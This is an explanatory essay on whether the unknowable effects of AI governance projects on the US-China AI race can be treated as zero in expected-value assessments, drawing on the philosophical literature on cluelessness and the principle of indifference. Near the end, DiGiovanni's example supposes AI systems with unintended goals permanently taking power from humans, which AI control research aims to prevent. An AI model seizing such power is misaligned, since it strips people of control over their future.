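# Can the race effects of AI governance work be ignored because they cancel out?

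## What race effects are and why an assessor might leave them out

AI governance is the work of shaping how governments and companies develop, secure and use artificial intelligence. The people who do it include lawyers who draft bills, researchers, campaigners, civil servants and diplomats. Charitable foundations fund some of this work, and people who want to reduce the dangers of AI build careers in it, so somebody has to judge what a given project is worth. Companies and states are competing to build the most capable systems, and governance work can alter that competition, though often nobody can tell in which direction. Anyone valuing a single project must then decide how to account for this effect.

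A *governance project* is research, advocacy, advice or institution-building that aims to change how states and companies regulate, secure or coordinate over AI. Its *race effect* is the change it makes to how fast or how carelessly rivals compete to build advanced AI; a positive race effect makes the race less dangerous. The careers charity 80,000 Hours explains in *China-related AI safety and governance* that a country that slows down to make its systems safer bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while the whole world shares the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe. Competitors therefore have a reason to cut corners on safety.

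The *direct benefit* of a project, D, is the value it creates other than by changing the race. Suppose auditors discover that a new model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen, and the developer fixes the model before release. The fix makes people safer even if no rival speeds up or slows down.

Since none of these outcomes is certain, an assessor works with credences and expected values. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. An *expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, suppose an assessor has a credence of 10% that an audit law will prevent an accident, values that prevention at 50 units, and expects no other direct benefit. Her expected direct benefit is 5 units. To get the law's total expected value, she must add its expected race effect. If that effect is minus 8 units, the total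 is minus 3 and she should oppose the law, but if it is zero, the law is still worth 5 units.

The claim under assessment is that when nobody can say whether a governance project would make the race more or less dangerous, its possible race effects cancel in expectation, so an assessor may value the project on its direct benefit alone. An assessor who accepts this claim enters zero for the race effect. Zero is as definite an answer as minus 8, so entering it goes further than admitting ignorance.

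### Four example projects

Four projects, imaginary but close to work that people already do, show how the difficulty arises.

(a) *Stricter enforcement of export controls on AI chips.* According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, these controls are central to American AI policy towards China, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. A project might campaign for more inspectors to trace smuggled chips. Its direct benefit would be that fewer chips reach security services that would use them for surveillance or repression. A rival short of chips may fall behind, which would give the leading developers time to be careful. But its government may also decide that it is in a contest for survival, spend heavily on its own chip industry and abandon what caution it had.

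(b) *Briefing officials on a rival's AI threat to win security rules for laboratories.* If the briefings succeed, laboratories will guard their models better, and criminals will find it harder to steal and misuse them. Better security also stops a lagging state from catching up by theft, which may ease the leading state's fear of losing its lead. But officials who have just heard how strong the rival is may respond by funding a faster national programme.

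(c) *Research on verifying a US-China agreement.* Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it, for example by monitoring large data centres. This research has a modest direct benefit, since domestic regulators could use the same tools on their own companies. Most of the hoped-for benefit comes from its effect on the race, because states that can check on each other have less to fear from agreeing to slow down. But a flawed method could persuade one side to slow down while the other cheats, and the prospect of a limit could make both sides speed up before it takes effect.

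(d) *A domestic law requiring independent audits of AI developers.* The direct benefit is that auditors would find some dangerous faults before release. Because the law binds every domestic developer, none of them gains by skipping the tests, which may ease the competition between them. It may also delay them all while foreign developers, perhaps less careful ones, continue. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* reports that the sponsor of California's SB-53, a 2025 law on transparency in AI development, dropped a third-party auditing requirement to keep the bill moving against industry opposition.

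Setting the race effect to zero removes little of the case for the audit law but nearly all of the case for verification research, because supporters want that research for its possible effect on the race.

### Where the worry about unforeseeable effects comes from

Philosophers have long discussed a more general form of this problem. Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends on all of its consequences, however far in the future. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argued that we know almost nothing about these consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* sets out his argument as follows. Acts that change which people come to exist normally have massive and inscrutable effects. Many of the most morally significant acts do this, and a very large number of trivial acts help cause acts that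 do. The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny fraction of the total.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2016) illustrates the mechanism in *Cluelessness* with a man who stops on his walk home from work to help an old lady across the road. Both of them then reach every later point of their journeys at a slightly different time. They delay some strangers and let others through, and those strangers in turn meet different people. Some of the people affected would have conceived a child that day, and a shift of a few seconds is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is a consequence of helping the old lady, and most of it matters more than her safe crossing.

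Greaves rejects both the claim that the effects of an act die away with time and the claim that so many good and bad effects must balance. G. E. Moore suggested the first in 1903, and J. J. C. Smart argued for it in 1973, but the number of people whose existence depends on the old lady's crossing grows from one generation to the next. Against the second, Greaves appeals to the theory of random walks, the mathematics of adding up many independent steps that are each as likely to go up as down. The typical distance of the total from zero grows with the square root of the number of steps, so the effects partly cancel but the remainder keeps growing. With a hundred effects of one unit each, the total lies on average about 8 units from zero, and with ten thousand effects about 80.

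The audit law may change the race a great deal, so the claim that race effects cancel can sensibly mean only that they cancel in expectation, before anyone knows the result. Greaves replies to Lenman in this way, arguing that effects as obscure as those of the street crossing add nothing to the difference in expected value between two acts.

Other philosophers also think that Lenman went too far. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for consequentialists*, argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, which gives us good reason to follow strategies based on them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, defends ordinary judgements of expected value even when there are high stakes that nobody can see, but adds that the unseen consequences still matter in principle. An assessor should likewise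 treat leaving race effects out of a sum as a decision about method, not as evidence that they are unimportant.

The temptation to leave race effects out is easiest to understand by looking at charity evaluation, where the data are better. Charity evaluators rank the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out insecticide-treated bednets, near the top for good done per dollar. As Greaves describes it, the standard calculation counts the deaths of children under five that the nets avert. It leaves out how saving those children changes the size of the population, though that effect could be larger than the one it counts. It also leaves out a possibility raised by Emily Clough, that when outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide less and citizens may stop demanding more. Evaluators have reasonably solid data on malaria deaths, but for the other effects they have arguments that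 point both ways, so they publish a figure for the deaths. Greaves does not endorse the omission. She observes that the ranking means what it is intended to mean only if counting the other effects would not overturn it, and she doubts that anyone can know that in this case.

An assessor of governance projects faces the same temptation, probably a stronger one. She can estimate how many faults auditors are likely to find by looking at how audits have worked in other industries. For the race effect she would have to make up a number, and the stakes are so high that this number would determine her conclusion. Suppose the audit law could make the race better or worse by 1,000 units. If her credence in the good outcome is 51%, the expected race effect is plus 20; at 49% it is minus 20. Either figure is much larger than a direct benefit of 5, and few people could justify choosing one credence over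 the other. A colleague with the same evidence but a slightly different credence would make the opposite recommendation. Leaving out the race effect makes the appraisal stable and lets others check it.

An assessor might also leave race effects out for fear of never reaching a decision. Greaves reports that many people sympathetic to effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, give little or nothing because they cannot tell whether their gifts help overall. Almost any governance project might affect the race, so a funder who refused to act until the direction of the effect was clear would fund very little.

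### What advisers and researchers say they do

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, comes closest to stating the claim openly. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, an online essay with the same title as Greaves's paper, quotes him on effects such as changes in who is born over the coming thousands of years. MacAskill says that any act may do harm through such effects, but the chance of harm cancels against the chance of doing more good than expected, and so "you end up going back to looking at the things you actually can estimate". DiGiovanni objects that not knowing which way the unforeseen consequences point doesn't imply that the good and bad ones balance exactly. Discovering a new consequence should also change what someone believes about those still undiscovered, which upsets the supposed balance.

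MacAskill was discussing butterfly effects, which differ from a race between states that watch each other's laboratories. The claim about race effects is therefore a reconstruction that applies his reasoning and the practice of the charity evaluators to AI competition. Neither MacAskill nor Greaves has published it as their position.

Careers advisers have mostly declined to take that step, at least in what they write. 80,000 Hours' 2023 guide, *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, lists reducing the risk of an "AI arms race" among the aims of governance work. It also warns that such work can do harm by "communicating about the risks of AI in a way that ratchets up geopolitical tensions", which is how the threat briefing in example (b) could go wrong. The guide says it may never be very clear when people are causing this kind of harm, and recommends that they ideally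 rule out any course of action that might have a big negative impact. Read strictly, this advice would exclude all four example projects, since each could plausibly make the race more dangerous.

80,000 Hours has also told readers to weigh the benefits and harms themselves. In *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024), it says that roles at AI companies aimed at reducing catastrophic risks, including some governance roles, are much more likely to do good than roles that plainly speed up AI progress. But whether a particular role does more good than harm depends on "weighing up lots of interrelated and contested concerns". In its guide to China-related careers, 80,000 Hours says that someone who joins a Chinese AI company to work on safety might reduce the risk, or might accelerate the technology and worsen race dynamics. It also cautions that someone who helps China and the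 West reach a useful compromise should ask what harmful uses of AI could follow from it.

80,000 Hours's guides are uneven on this point, however. The one on jobs in the US government rates the risk of inadvertent harm as higher than in most other governance careers, but its three examples don't include racing: tying AI safety to one political camp, suggesting that somebody has the risks under control when nobody has, and suppressing beneficial technology. 80,000 Hours warns that jobs in the Defense Department could do harm, but gives no such warning for jobs in the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls of example (a). The section on harm in its advocacy guide is about reputation, mainly the damage that a clumsy campaigner does to allies, although a note grants that well-intentioned policy can backfire. Where these guides do mention race effects, they do so only as a caution,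 which gives readers nothing they can use to compare two projects.

People who argue about slowing AI down have often made the opposite mistake of treating the race as decisive. In *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts research group, lists the reasons colleagues gave her for not even considering a slowdown (Grace, 2022). One of the first, which she takes from the blogger Scott Alexander, is that a push for restraint would mostly slow the United States and its more careful companies, so reckless developers elsewhere would reach advanced AI first. This objection applies almost word for word to the audit law of example (d). Grace has no strong view on whether any particular slowdown is wise, but she objects that people dismissed a large family of options before thinking much about them. She suspects they habitually treat any nonzero pressure as irresistible,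 when in practice such things "often come down to actual finite quantities".

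## The argument that race effects cancel, step by step

Written out for a single project, the argument for leaving race effects out has four steps.

1. A project's total expected value is its expected direct benefit, D, plus its expected race effect.
2. Nobody can say whether the race effect would be good or bad.
3. So the expected race effect is zero.
4. So the project's total expected value is D, and D alone decides whether to back it.

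Step 1 holds. D excludes the race effect, so an assessor who adds the two counts nothing twice. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the two parts are linked. For example, auditors might find more faults in a frantic race than in a calm one. The assessor has to allow for that when she estimates D, but she can still add the two parts. Step 4 follows from steps 1 and 3 for anyone who ranks options by expected value. The weak point is the move from step 2 to step 3.

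### When the expected race effect is zero

Let p be the probability that the race effect is good, g its average size if it is good, and h its average size if it is bad. Then

expected race effect = p·g − (1 − p)·h

If the audit law has a 60% chance of improving the race by 100 units and a 40% chance of worsening it by 100, its expected race effect is plus 20. The expression equals zero only when p·g equals (1 − p)·h, or in other words when

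p/(1 − p) = h/g

The left side is the odds that the effect is good, and the right side is the size of the bad effect relative to the good one. If a project might also have no effect on the race, p is the probability that the effect is good given that there is one. The chance of no effect then shrinks the whole sum but doesn't change the condition for it to be zero.

Getting from step 2 to step 3 therefore takes two further assumptions:

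2a. The evidence gives no more reason to expect a good race effect than a bad one, so p = 0.5.

2b. A good race effect would be as large as a bad one, so g = h.

Not knowing the direction of an effect is relevant to 2a at most. It is not evidence about the sizes of the possible gain and loss, and these matter because an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 300 has an expected loss of 100. Other combinations of probability and size also give an expected effect of zero, such as p = 0.75 with h three times g, but someone who cannot tell the direction has no reason to believe that any of them holds.

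The odds must also be almost exactly even. In the audit law example, where the race effect is 1,000 units either way and the direct benefit is 5, the expected race effect is smaller than the direct benefit only when p is between 0.4975 and 0.5025. A reader commenting on the forum post *Consequentialism and cluelessness* made the same point about saving a child. For anyone with precise probabilities, the commenter argued, it would be surprising if the direct effect on the child were the tie-breaker, given how much else is at stake. The assessor therefore needs an argument that the odds are exactly equal, since a hunch that they are "about fifty-fifty" is not enough.

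### Cancelling in fact

Effects that cancel in expectation may not cancel in the actual outcome. The post *Expectations are not Outcomes* illustrates this with a quantity that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Its expected value is zero, but the quantity itself is never zero.

Greaves's random walk, described earlier, is an argument against the claim that the effects in fact balance. The total of a hundred one-unit effects is on average about 8 units from zero, by the formula √(2n/π), where n is the number of effects. The chance that the total is exactly zero is only about 8%. About 62% of the time, the total is larger in size than a direct benefit of 5, and in half of those cases it counts against the project, even though each effect is only a fifth as large as the benefit. Greaves disagrees on these grounds with the economist Tyler Cowen, who had regarded cancellation as an adequate answer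 to the cluelessness worry, at least for big actions.

Effects are more likely to cancel when they are independent, and race effects probably aren't. If the audit law convinces a rival government that American developers are slowing down, that government's ministries, chipmakers and AI companies are likely to react in the same direction. Their effects would then add up rather than cancel, just as a hundred one-unit effects with the same sign add up to 100.

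Greaves accepts the implication that nobody can justifiably be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually have better results than another. She argues that people still have guidance, because they can choose by expected value instead.

### Cancelling in expectation

She argues for this by considering two possible acts, A1 and A2, and two possible outcomes, E1 and E2. On one hypothesis, A1 would lead to E1 and A2 to E2. On the reverse hypothesis, A1 would lead to E2 and A2 to E1.

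Suppose a legislature can hold a hearing on the audit bill (A1) or cancel it (A2). Either choice changes the traffic around the building by a few seconds, which could determine whether two engineers meet in a queue and go on to found a reckless AI company (E1) or never meet (E2). Holding the hearing could lead to E1 and cancelling it to E2, or the reverse. There is no reason to favour either pairing, so Greaves argues that a rational person has equal credence in both.

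The arithmetic is short. Write q for the credence in the first pairing, and V(E1) and V(E2) for the values of the outcomes. This possibility then adds to the difference in expected value between A1 and A2

q·[V(E1) − V(E2)] + (1 − q)·[V(E2) − V(E1)] = (2q − 1)·[V(E1) − V(E2)]

When q is one half, this is zero, no matter how much depends on whether the engineers meet. If the same is true of every unforeseeable effect, those effects together contribute nothing, and the foreseeable effects determine which act has the higher expected value.

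This reasoning supplies both missing assumptions. The two pairings swap the same two outcomes, so the legislature would gain under one pairing exactly what it would lose under the other, which means g = h. Equal credence in the two pairings gives p = 0.5. An assessor who knows only that she cannot tell which way the audit law would push the race has not established either assumption.

The term "unforeseeable" also covers fewer effects than it seems to. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if there is clear overall reason to think it more likely under one option than another, even if it is very unlikely under both. If a threat briefing raises the chance of a crash weapons programme from one in a thousand to two in a thousand, the programme should be included in the sum. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes Lenman's "invisible" consequences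 as entirely unknowable. A rival's response to a new law is hard to predict, but officials and analysts have some evidence about it.

### Comparing the options that are available

In this argument, an effect is a difference between two things an agent could do. Greaves uses this point against Fred Feldman, who held that people are even more clueless about expected value than about actual results. His argument requires estimating each act's expected value separately, which is unnecessary and far harder than estimating the difference between two acts.

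For the same reason, an assessor should include in the sum the difference between the race effect of backing a project and that of the best alternative. The comparison should not be with a world in which nobody influences the race, because no funder can choose that world. If a foundation turns down the audit campaign, it will spend the money on something else or keep it. The campaign's staff will take other jobs, perhaps at AI companies, and the legislature will pass another bill or none while developers go on competing.

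Sometimes an assessor knows that difference without knowing either effect. Suppose one draft of the audit law uses government inspectors and another uses licensed private firms, and both would delay developers equally and look the same to foreign governments. Both drafts then have the same race effect, whether it is plus 300 or minus 300. It cancels in the comparison without any assumption about probabilities, so the draft whose auditors find more faults is better. The assessor can't compare the audit law with the threat briefing this way, because the two affect the race by different routes.

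### Lenman's objection

Lenman anticipated the appeal to expected value and objected that it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that two propositions get equal credence when they are evidentially symmetric, meaning that we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Greaves agrees that her argument needs some form of this principle. Without it, we could not object to someone who gave 0.9 credence to the hearing bringing the engineers together while admitting that she had no reason to favour that pairing.

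The principle contradicts itself if people apply it without restriction. Greaves imagines that someone is about to draw a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each book has a cover of a single colour. The book is either red or not red, and you have no evidence favouring either, so the principle gives a credence of 1/2 in red. But the book is also either red, green, blue, yellow or some other colour, so the principle gives 1/5, the figure in Greaves's lecture slides. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions, where a partition is a list of exclusive possibilities that covers every case.

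Race effects raise this problem too. Suppose a rise in dangerous racing would cost 1,000 units and a fall would gain 1,000. If an assessor divides the possibilities into "racing rises", "racing falls" and "racing stays the same", she gives each a probability of 1/3, and the expected race effect is zero. If she starts instead with "racing rises or it does not", she gives a rise 1/2 and splits the other half equally between a fall and no change, so the expected effect is minus 250. Starting with "racing falls or it does not" gives plus 250. Her evidence is the same in all three calculations, but in two of them the expected race effect is far larger than a direct benefit of 5.

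Calling the three-way division fairer because it treats rising and falling alike assumes that the two are equally likely, which is what step 3 was meant to show. Other divisions are just as natural to someone analysing policy. An assessor might list three ways the law could worsen the race and two ways it could ease it. If she gives each of the five a credence of 1/5 and keeps the same stakes, p is 0.4 and the expected effect is minus 200. She could change the answer again by adding a sixth.

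The problem is worse for continuous quantities, because they often have several natural scales. Suppose an assessor knows only that a rival will take between one and four years to catch up if the law passes. If she spreads her credence evenly over the years, the probability that it takes more than two is 2/3. But she could just as well spread it evenly over the rival's pace, which lies between a quarter of the gap and the whole gap per year. Taking more than two years means closing less than half the gap per year, which now has a probability of 1/3. The best-known puzzle of this kind is Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle exceeds a certain length depends on how one describes the random draw. *Against Self-Location* (2024) draws on it to argue that reason alone does not establish indifference as a rule for self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about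 one's own place in the world.

*The Principles of Probability* (2025) considers a single trial that must either succeed or fail. The principle of indifference gives success a probability of 1/2, but no longer does so once the premises also state that success is good. Getting 1/2 back requires an explicit assumption that whether the trial succeeds is independent of success being good. That assumption is harmless for a coin, but in a race, governments and companies work to bring about the outcomes they consider good and to prevent those they fear. An assessor who sets p at 0.5 would therefore have to defend the assumption.

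According to Greaves, there is a widespread consensus that philosophers should abandon the principle of indifference. Many who reject it think that constraints on credences come from observed frequencies or known mechanisms. On that view, an assessor would have very little to go on, since few past races resemble this one, and she would have no basis for setting the expected race effect to zero. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues that adopting an indifference principle normally means confusing risk, where one knows the probabilities, as with a fair coin, with uncertainty, where one does not. Hajek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, calls indifference a leading candidate for constraining people's probabilities but argues that it has serious problems besides the familiar ones.

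*Consequentialism and cluelessness* reports two other objections from Lenman and answers both. The first is that when the unseen stakes are so vast, a consequentialist has only an extremely weak reason to save one life. The post replies that a life is worth just as much whatever else may be at stake. Lenman also called it "surely a sophistry" to treat a zero that reflects total ignorance like a zero that reflects knowledge that nothing significant will follow. The post replies that the difference should affect our attitudes: the ignorant agent should feel far more torn and badly want more information, but she need not choose differently if she cannot get any.

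This difference can be large. For example, a project might have a direct benefit of 5 and an even chance of improving or worsening the race by 1,000. An assessor who must decide now expects 5 units from backing it. If she could first learn the direction of the race effect, she would back the project only when the effect was good, and would gain 1,005 units half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 502.5. The information is therefore worth 497.5 units, nearly a hundred times the direct benefit. It would be worth nothing if she already knew that the project would not affect the race. So even an assessor who is justified in counting the expected race effect as zero may have good reason to postpone the decision and study the race.

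### Restricting the principle of indifference

*Consequentialism and cluelessness* answers Lenman by denying that any principle is needed. It argues that someone who suggests a rescued child might be the ancestor of a future Hitler has given no reason against the rescue unless she can show that rescuing the child makes such a descendant more likely. Until she does, the estimate of one life saved stands. This is the right burden of proof for idle speculation, but race effects are different because critics of the audit law do offer a reason: the law would delay careful developers while others continue.

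Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes that nobody can defend the principle independently. But she argues that practical rationality requires it, so rejecting it would mean giving up all of rationality along with consequentialism.

Greaves is more optimistic. She argues that the paradoxes refute the unrestricted principle, but that some restricted version may survive, since almost any true principle is a special case of some natural generalisation that is false. In some cases people plainly rely on a restricted version. If you know only that someone is about to flip a coin, and not whether it is fair, any credence in heads other than 1/2 seems unacceptably arbitrary. Her other example is medical statistics, where doctors can draw conclusions about a treatment from a trial only by combining its results with some view of what was reasonable to believe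 beforehand. Statisticians usually start from a "flat" prior, which favours no answer. Someone who rejected every such assumption would have no grounds for trusting a doctor's advice about what a test result means.

The medical example is weaker support than the coin for assuming that race effects are zero. As a trial enrols more patients, the data outweigh the starting assumption, and researchers who began with different priors come to agree. There may be little data on a race effect, in which case the assessor's conclusion will be the same as her starting assumption.

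Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction for most cases of interest. She thinks people can still recognise some cases where indifference is appropriate, such as helping the old lady across the road. For any story in which helping her leads to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is a precise and equally plausible counterpart in which not helping her does. The hearing and the two engineers fit this pattern.

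In a 2010 paper on evidential symmetry, Roger White defends the principle by blaming the paradoxes on careless judgements of symmetry, made before anyone assigns a probability. If "red" is symmetric with both "not red" and "blue", then "blue" should be symmetric with "not red", but blue is only one of many ways of not being red. "Racing rises" and "racing does not rise" are unequal in the same way, since the latter includes both falling and staying the same. White's reasoning assumes that symmetry carries over from one pair to the next, which may fail if some propositions are incomparable on the evidence. Greaves finds his diagnosis persuasive but thinks it only moves the problem, since someone must still say which propositions are symmetric. An assessor therefore has to show that her reasons for expecting "better" and "worse" are on a par, not just that she can't choose between them.

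Greaves does not extend the restricted principle to what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. She says that no remotely plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive. In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If Yim is right, an assessor can no longer assume that even the effects of two engineers meeting by chance cancel out, and has no more reason than before to count the effect of the rival's reaction to the law as zero.

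## How to test whether a race effect is symmetric

The hearing that brings two engineers together is a case of *simple cluelessness*, because for every story in which acting does harm, there is an equally plausible one in which not acting does the same harm. Greaves gives three conditions for *complex cluelessness*: there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of another, there are some reasons to think the reverse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

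Her main example is the effect of bednets on population size. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be harmful and serious arguments that it would not. The case that the world has too many people rests on different evidence from the case that it has too few, so the two aren't symmetric, and giving them equal credence would need its own justification.

Someone assessing governance projects needs a way to tell which kind of cluelessness they face. The two tests below are based on arguments from this literature, but neither is an established method.

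### The mirror test

1. Write down a causal story in which backing the project makes the race more dangerous. Name the people involved, what they learn and why they respond as they do.
2. Swap "back the project" and "do not back it", and change nothing else.
3. Ask whether the swapped story is as plausible as the original. If it is, cross out both. If not, the effect belongs in the sum.
4. Do the same for the stories in which the project makes the race safer.

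One effect of the threat briefing in example (b) passes this test and another fails. Suppose one of two deputies will attend, whichever is free, and the assessor knows nothing about either. On the way to the briefing, the deputy meets an old colleague, and their conversation eventually leads to a reckless person running a national AI programme. In the swapped story there is no briefing, so the deputy walks to the canteen instead, and a chance meeting there has the same result. The two stories are equally plausible, so the assessor can treat these effects as cancelling out.

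The briefing tells officials that a rival is close to overtaking them, and they fund a faster programme because they are alarmed. In the swapped story, officials hear nothing, and that alarms them into funding a faster programme. This is far less plausible, so the effect doesn't cancel out and stays in the sum. The other three projects fail the symmetry test in the same way.

| Project | A story in which backing it worsens the race | The same story with the options swapped |
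|---|---|---|
| (a) Chip controls | Inspectors cut off a rival's chips, and its government, feeling under siege, drops its safety rules. | Inspectors let the chips through, and the government feels under siege and drops its safety rules. |
| (c) Verification research | Researchers publish a flawed method, and a state that trusts it slows down while its rival cheats. | Researchers publish nothing, and a state that trusts their method slows down while its rival cheats. |
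| (d) Audit law | Audits delay careful domestic developers, and less careful foreign ones catch up. | The absence of audits delays the domestic developers, and the foreign ones catch up. |

Step 2 requires the same story reversed, but it is easy to settle for any story on the other side. For example, a rival with plenty of chips might catch up and frighten the leading developers into cutting corners. States might sign an agreement anyway and rely on a cruder method of checking it. Without audits, an accident might lead to a shutdown that delays domestic developers for longer than the audits would have. Each of these is a new mechanism, and its likelihood depends on different facts from the original's. They belong in the sum as reasons to back the projects, but the assessor has no grounds for assuming that they exactly offset the reasons against.

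Loose wording can also hide a failure of symmetry. "The project might make things worse" and "the project might make things better" look perfectly symmetric. Greaves notes that complex cases appear symmetric when described as competing reasons with no agreed way to weigh them, but that the symmetry disappears on a closer look. This is why you name people and motives in step 1.

If a race effect fails the mirror test, an assessor can't use symmetry as a reason to count it as zero, but the failure isn't evidence that the overall effect is good or bad.

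### The sweetening test

Her own willingness to choose is a second check. Buridan's Ass, a donkey in an old philosophical example, stands between two equally good piles of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Greaves remarks that most people would pick one without discomfort, because they know the piles are equal. Adding a carrot to one pile would settle the choice.

The logic is short. If A and B are exactly equal in value, then A plus something good is better than A, and therefore better than B. So if adding a small benefit to A does not make it better than B, the two were never equal. To run the test on a project:

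1. Leave out the direct benefit and compare only the race effects of backing the project and of the best alternative.
2. Add a small, certain benefit to backing it, and ask whether that settles the choice.
3. Take that benefit away, add it to the alternative, and ask again.

If the assessor prefers whichever option has the added benefit, the options were tied or very nearly tied. If she prefers the same option both times, that option was already better. If neither addition leads her to prefer one option, she has not ranked them, and it would be inaccurate to say she considers them equal.

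The argument for leaving out race effects depends on this test, because the direct benefit serves as the carrot. Claiming that a direct benefit of 5 settles the matter assumes that the race effects were tied, or close enough for 5 units to decide between them.

Two drafts of the audit law with identical race effects pass the test, since we would choose the draft that finds one more fault. The four projects fail it. Someone who can't tell whether stricter chip enforcement would provoke or restrain a rival would hardly make up her mind on learning that the inspectors will also collect a few thousand dollars in fines. Free software for domestic regulators wouldn't persuade her to back verification research if she fears the research could help a state cheat. A briefing might teach officials to use stronger passwords, and an audit law might give developers tidier records, but neither benefit would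 settle a serious disagreement about the race.

Hesitation is imperfect evidence, though. If an assessor's estimate of a race effect moved by 50 units each time she thought about it, a benefit of one unit would seem irrelevant even if her best estimate were exactly zero. When the tests disagree, the mirror test deserves more weight because it depends on the causal stories rather than how decided she feels.

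The philosopher Caspar Hare raised a harder puzzle in a 2010 paper. Suppose a foundation must hire one of two consultants. One will bring about a strict treaty with intrusive surveillance, the other a looser treaty with more freedom, and a fair coin has decided which will do which. The assessor can't rank the treaties, and a small saving wouldn't change that. The first consultant is slightly cheaper. He seems the better choice, because both consultants offer an even chance of either treaty and hiring him also saves money. But if the assessor knew how the coin had landed, she would be comparing one treaty plus a small saving with the other treaty, and she would have no preference. The puzzle is why the saving should decide the choice when she doesn't know how the coin landed.

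Hare's *Take the Sugar* argues for choosing the option with the bonus. On that view, an assessor can ignore an effect that passes the mirror test, even when its possible outcomes are hard to compare, and decide by the direct benefit. On the rival view, she should defer to what she would prefer if she were fully informed, and she cannot rank the options even if the effect is perfectly symmetric. DiGiovanni lists Hare among the sources of the objection that incomparability violates plausible principles of deference. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. DiGiovanni replies that these principles do not establish which option has the better expected consequences.

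### Mechanisms nobody has thought of

An assessor who accepts all this can still weigh the mechanisms she knows about, however lopsided, and make the weaker claim that the ones nobody has thought of cancel out. DiGiovanni attributes this reasoning to MacAskill and to Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher. Soares wrote that when he has no idea what surprises lie ahead, and no reason to think they make an event more or less likely, he doesn't change his credence but expects it to vary more in future.

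The mirror test can't support this claim, because it requires swapping the options in a specific story, and no one can state the story here. The assessor would have to apply the principle of indifference directly to her own ignorance.

DiGiovanni's objection is part of what he calls the *unawareness argument*, which is about people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at any time. The argument has three premises. First, to prefer one act to another on those grounds, you must have reason to think that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it the higher expected value. Second, you have no such reason if your picture of the consequences is coarse enough. Third, everyone's picture is that coarse, partly because many consequences have not occurred to anyone. He concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any act to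 any other on these grounds, though rules such as honesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide people.

The claim that unknown effects cancel would block the third premise. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, develops the earlier objection that each discovery should change beliefs about what remains undiscovered. The size of the change should depend on how likely you were to make that discovery, given what else there is to find. But people search in biased ways. They may think of hypotheses that favour acting because they want to act, or of hypotheses against it because they fear doing harm. Their personal interests and the people they happen to talk to also affect which hypotheses they consider. DiGiovanni sees no good way to add up these biases.

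An example with invented numbers shows how this could upset an appraisal. An assessor thinks the undiscovered effects of the audit law are equally likely to be harmful overall, with a loss of 1,000 units, or helpful overall, with a gain of 1,000. She then learns that audit reports could leak a leading developer's methods to its rivals, a harm she had missed. If her search turns up a harm 60% of the time when the undiscovered effects are harmful overall and 40% of the time when they are helpful, her credence that the rest are harmful rises to 60%, for an expected loss of 200. If she tends to notice harms anyway, and the rates are 90% and 80%, her credence rises only to about 53%, for an expected loss of about 59. She can't tell which pair of rates describes her, and either expected loss is many times larger than a direct benefit of 5.

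Robi Rahman commented on DiGiovanni's 2026 essay that it is good news if discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, because we should then correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions, which leaves the overall correction unclear rather than zero.

A better reply is that a symmetry can be reasonable before a discovery even if the discovery breaks it. If you know that a coin is bent but not which way, a credence of 0.5 in heads is sensible before the first toss. Seeing one head should raise it, but that doesn't show 0.5 was a mistake. The objection is therefore weak against an assessor who has discovered nothing so far. But few assessors are in that position, because anyone who has thought seriously about the audit law has already found several mechanisms. To treat the rest as symmetric, she would have to explain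 why the ones she has found are no evidence about them.

DiGiovanni also argues that familiar possibilities leave too much uncertain. His example is AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from doing harm even if they have goals their makers didn't intend. This work could reduce the chance that such systems permanently take power from humans, but it could also speed up AI development or make companies complacent. He lets the change in that chance range from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of one, and says he made up these figures because nobody has grounds for narrower ones. In his model, the work is beneficial under some estimates and harmful under others. This shows what follows from ranges that wide, but a critic with evidence for narrower ones could use those instead.

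### The 2026 competition

In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum invited critiques of the argument. Macroscopic Ventures funded the prizes, and one way to enter was to challenge a specific premise (EA Forum, *CFP*). *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Aldred 2026) reports that 76 essays came in. The judges awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. Their decision is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and another, Jesse Clifton, had supplied some of the argument's key points.

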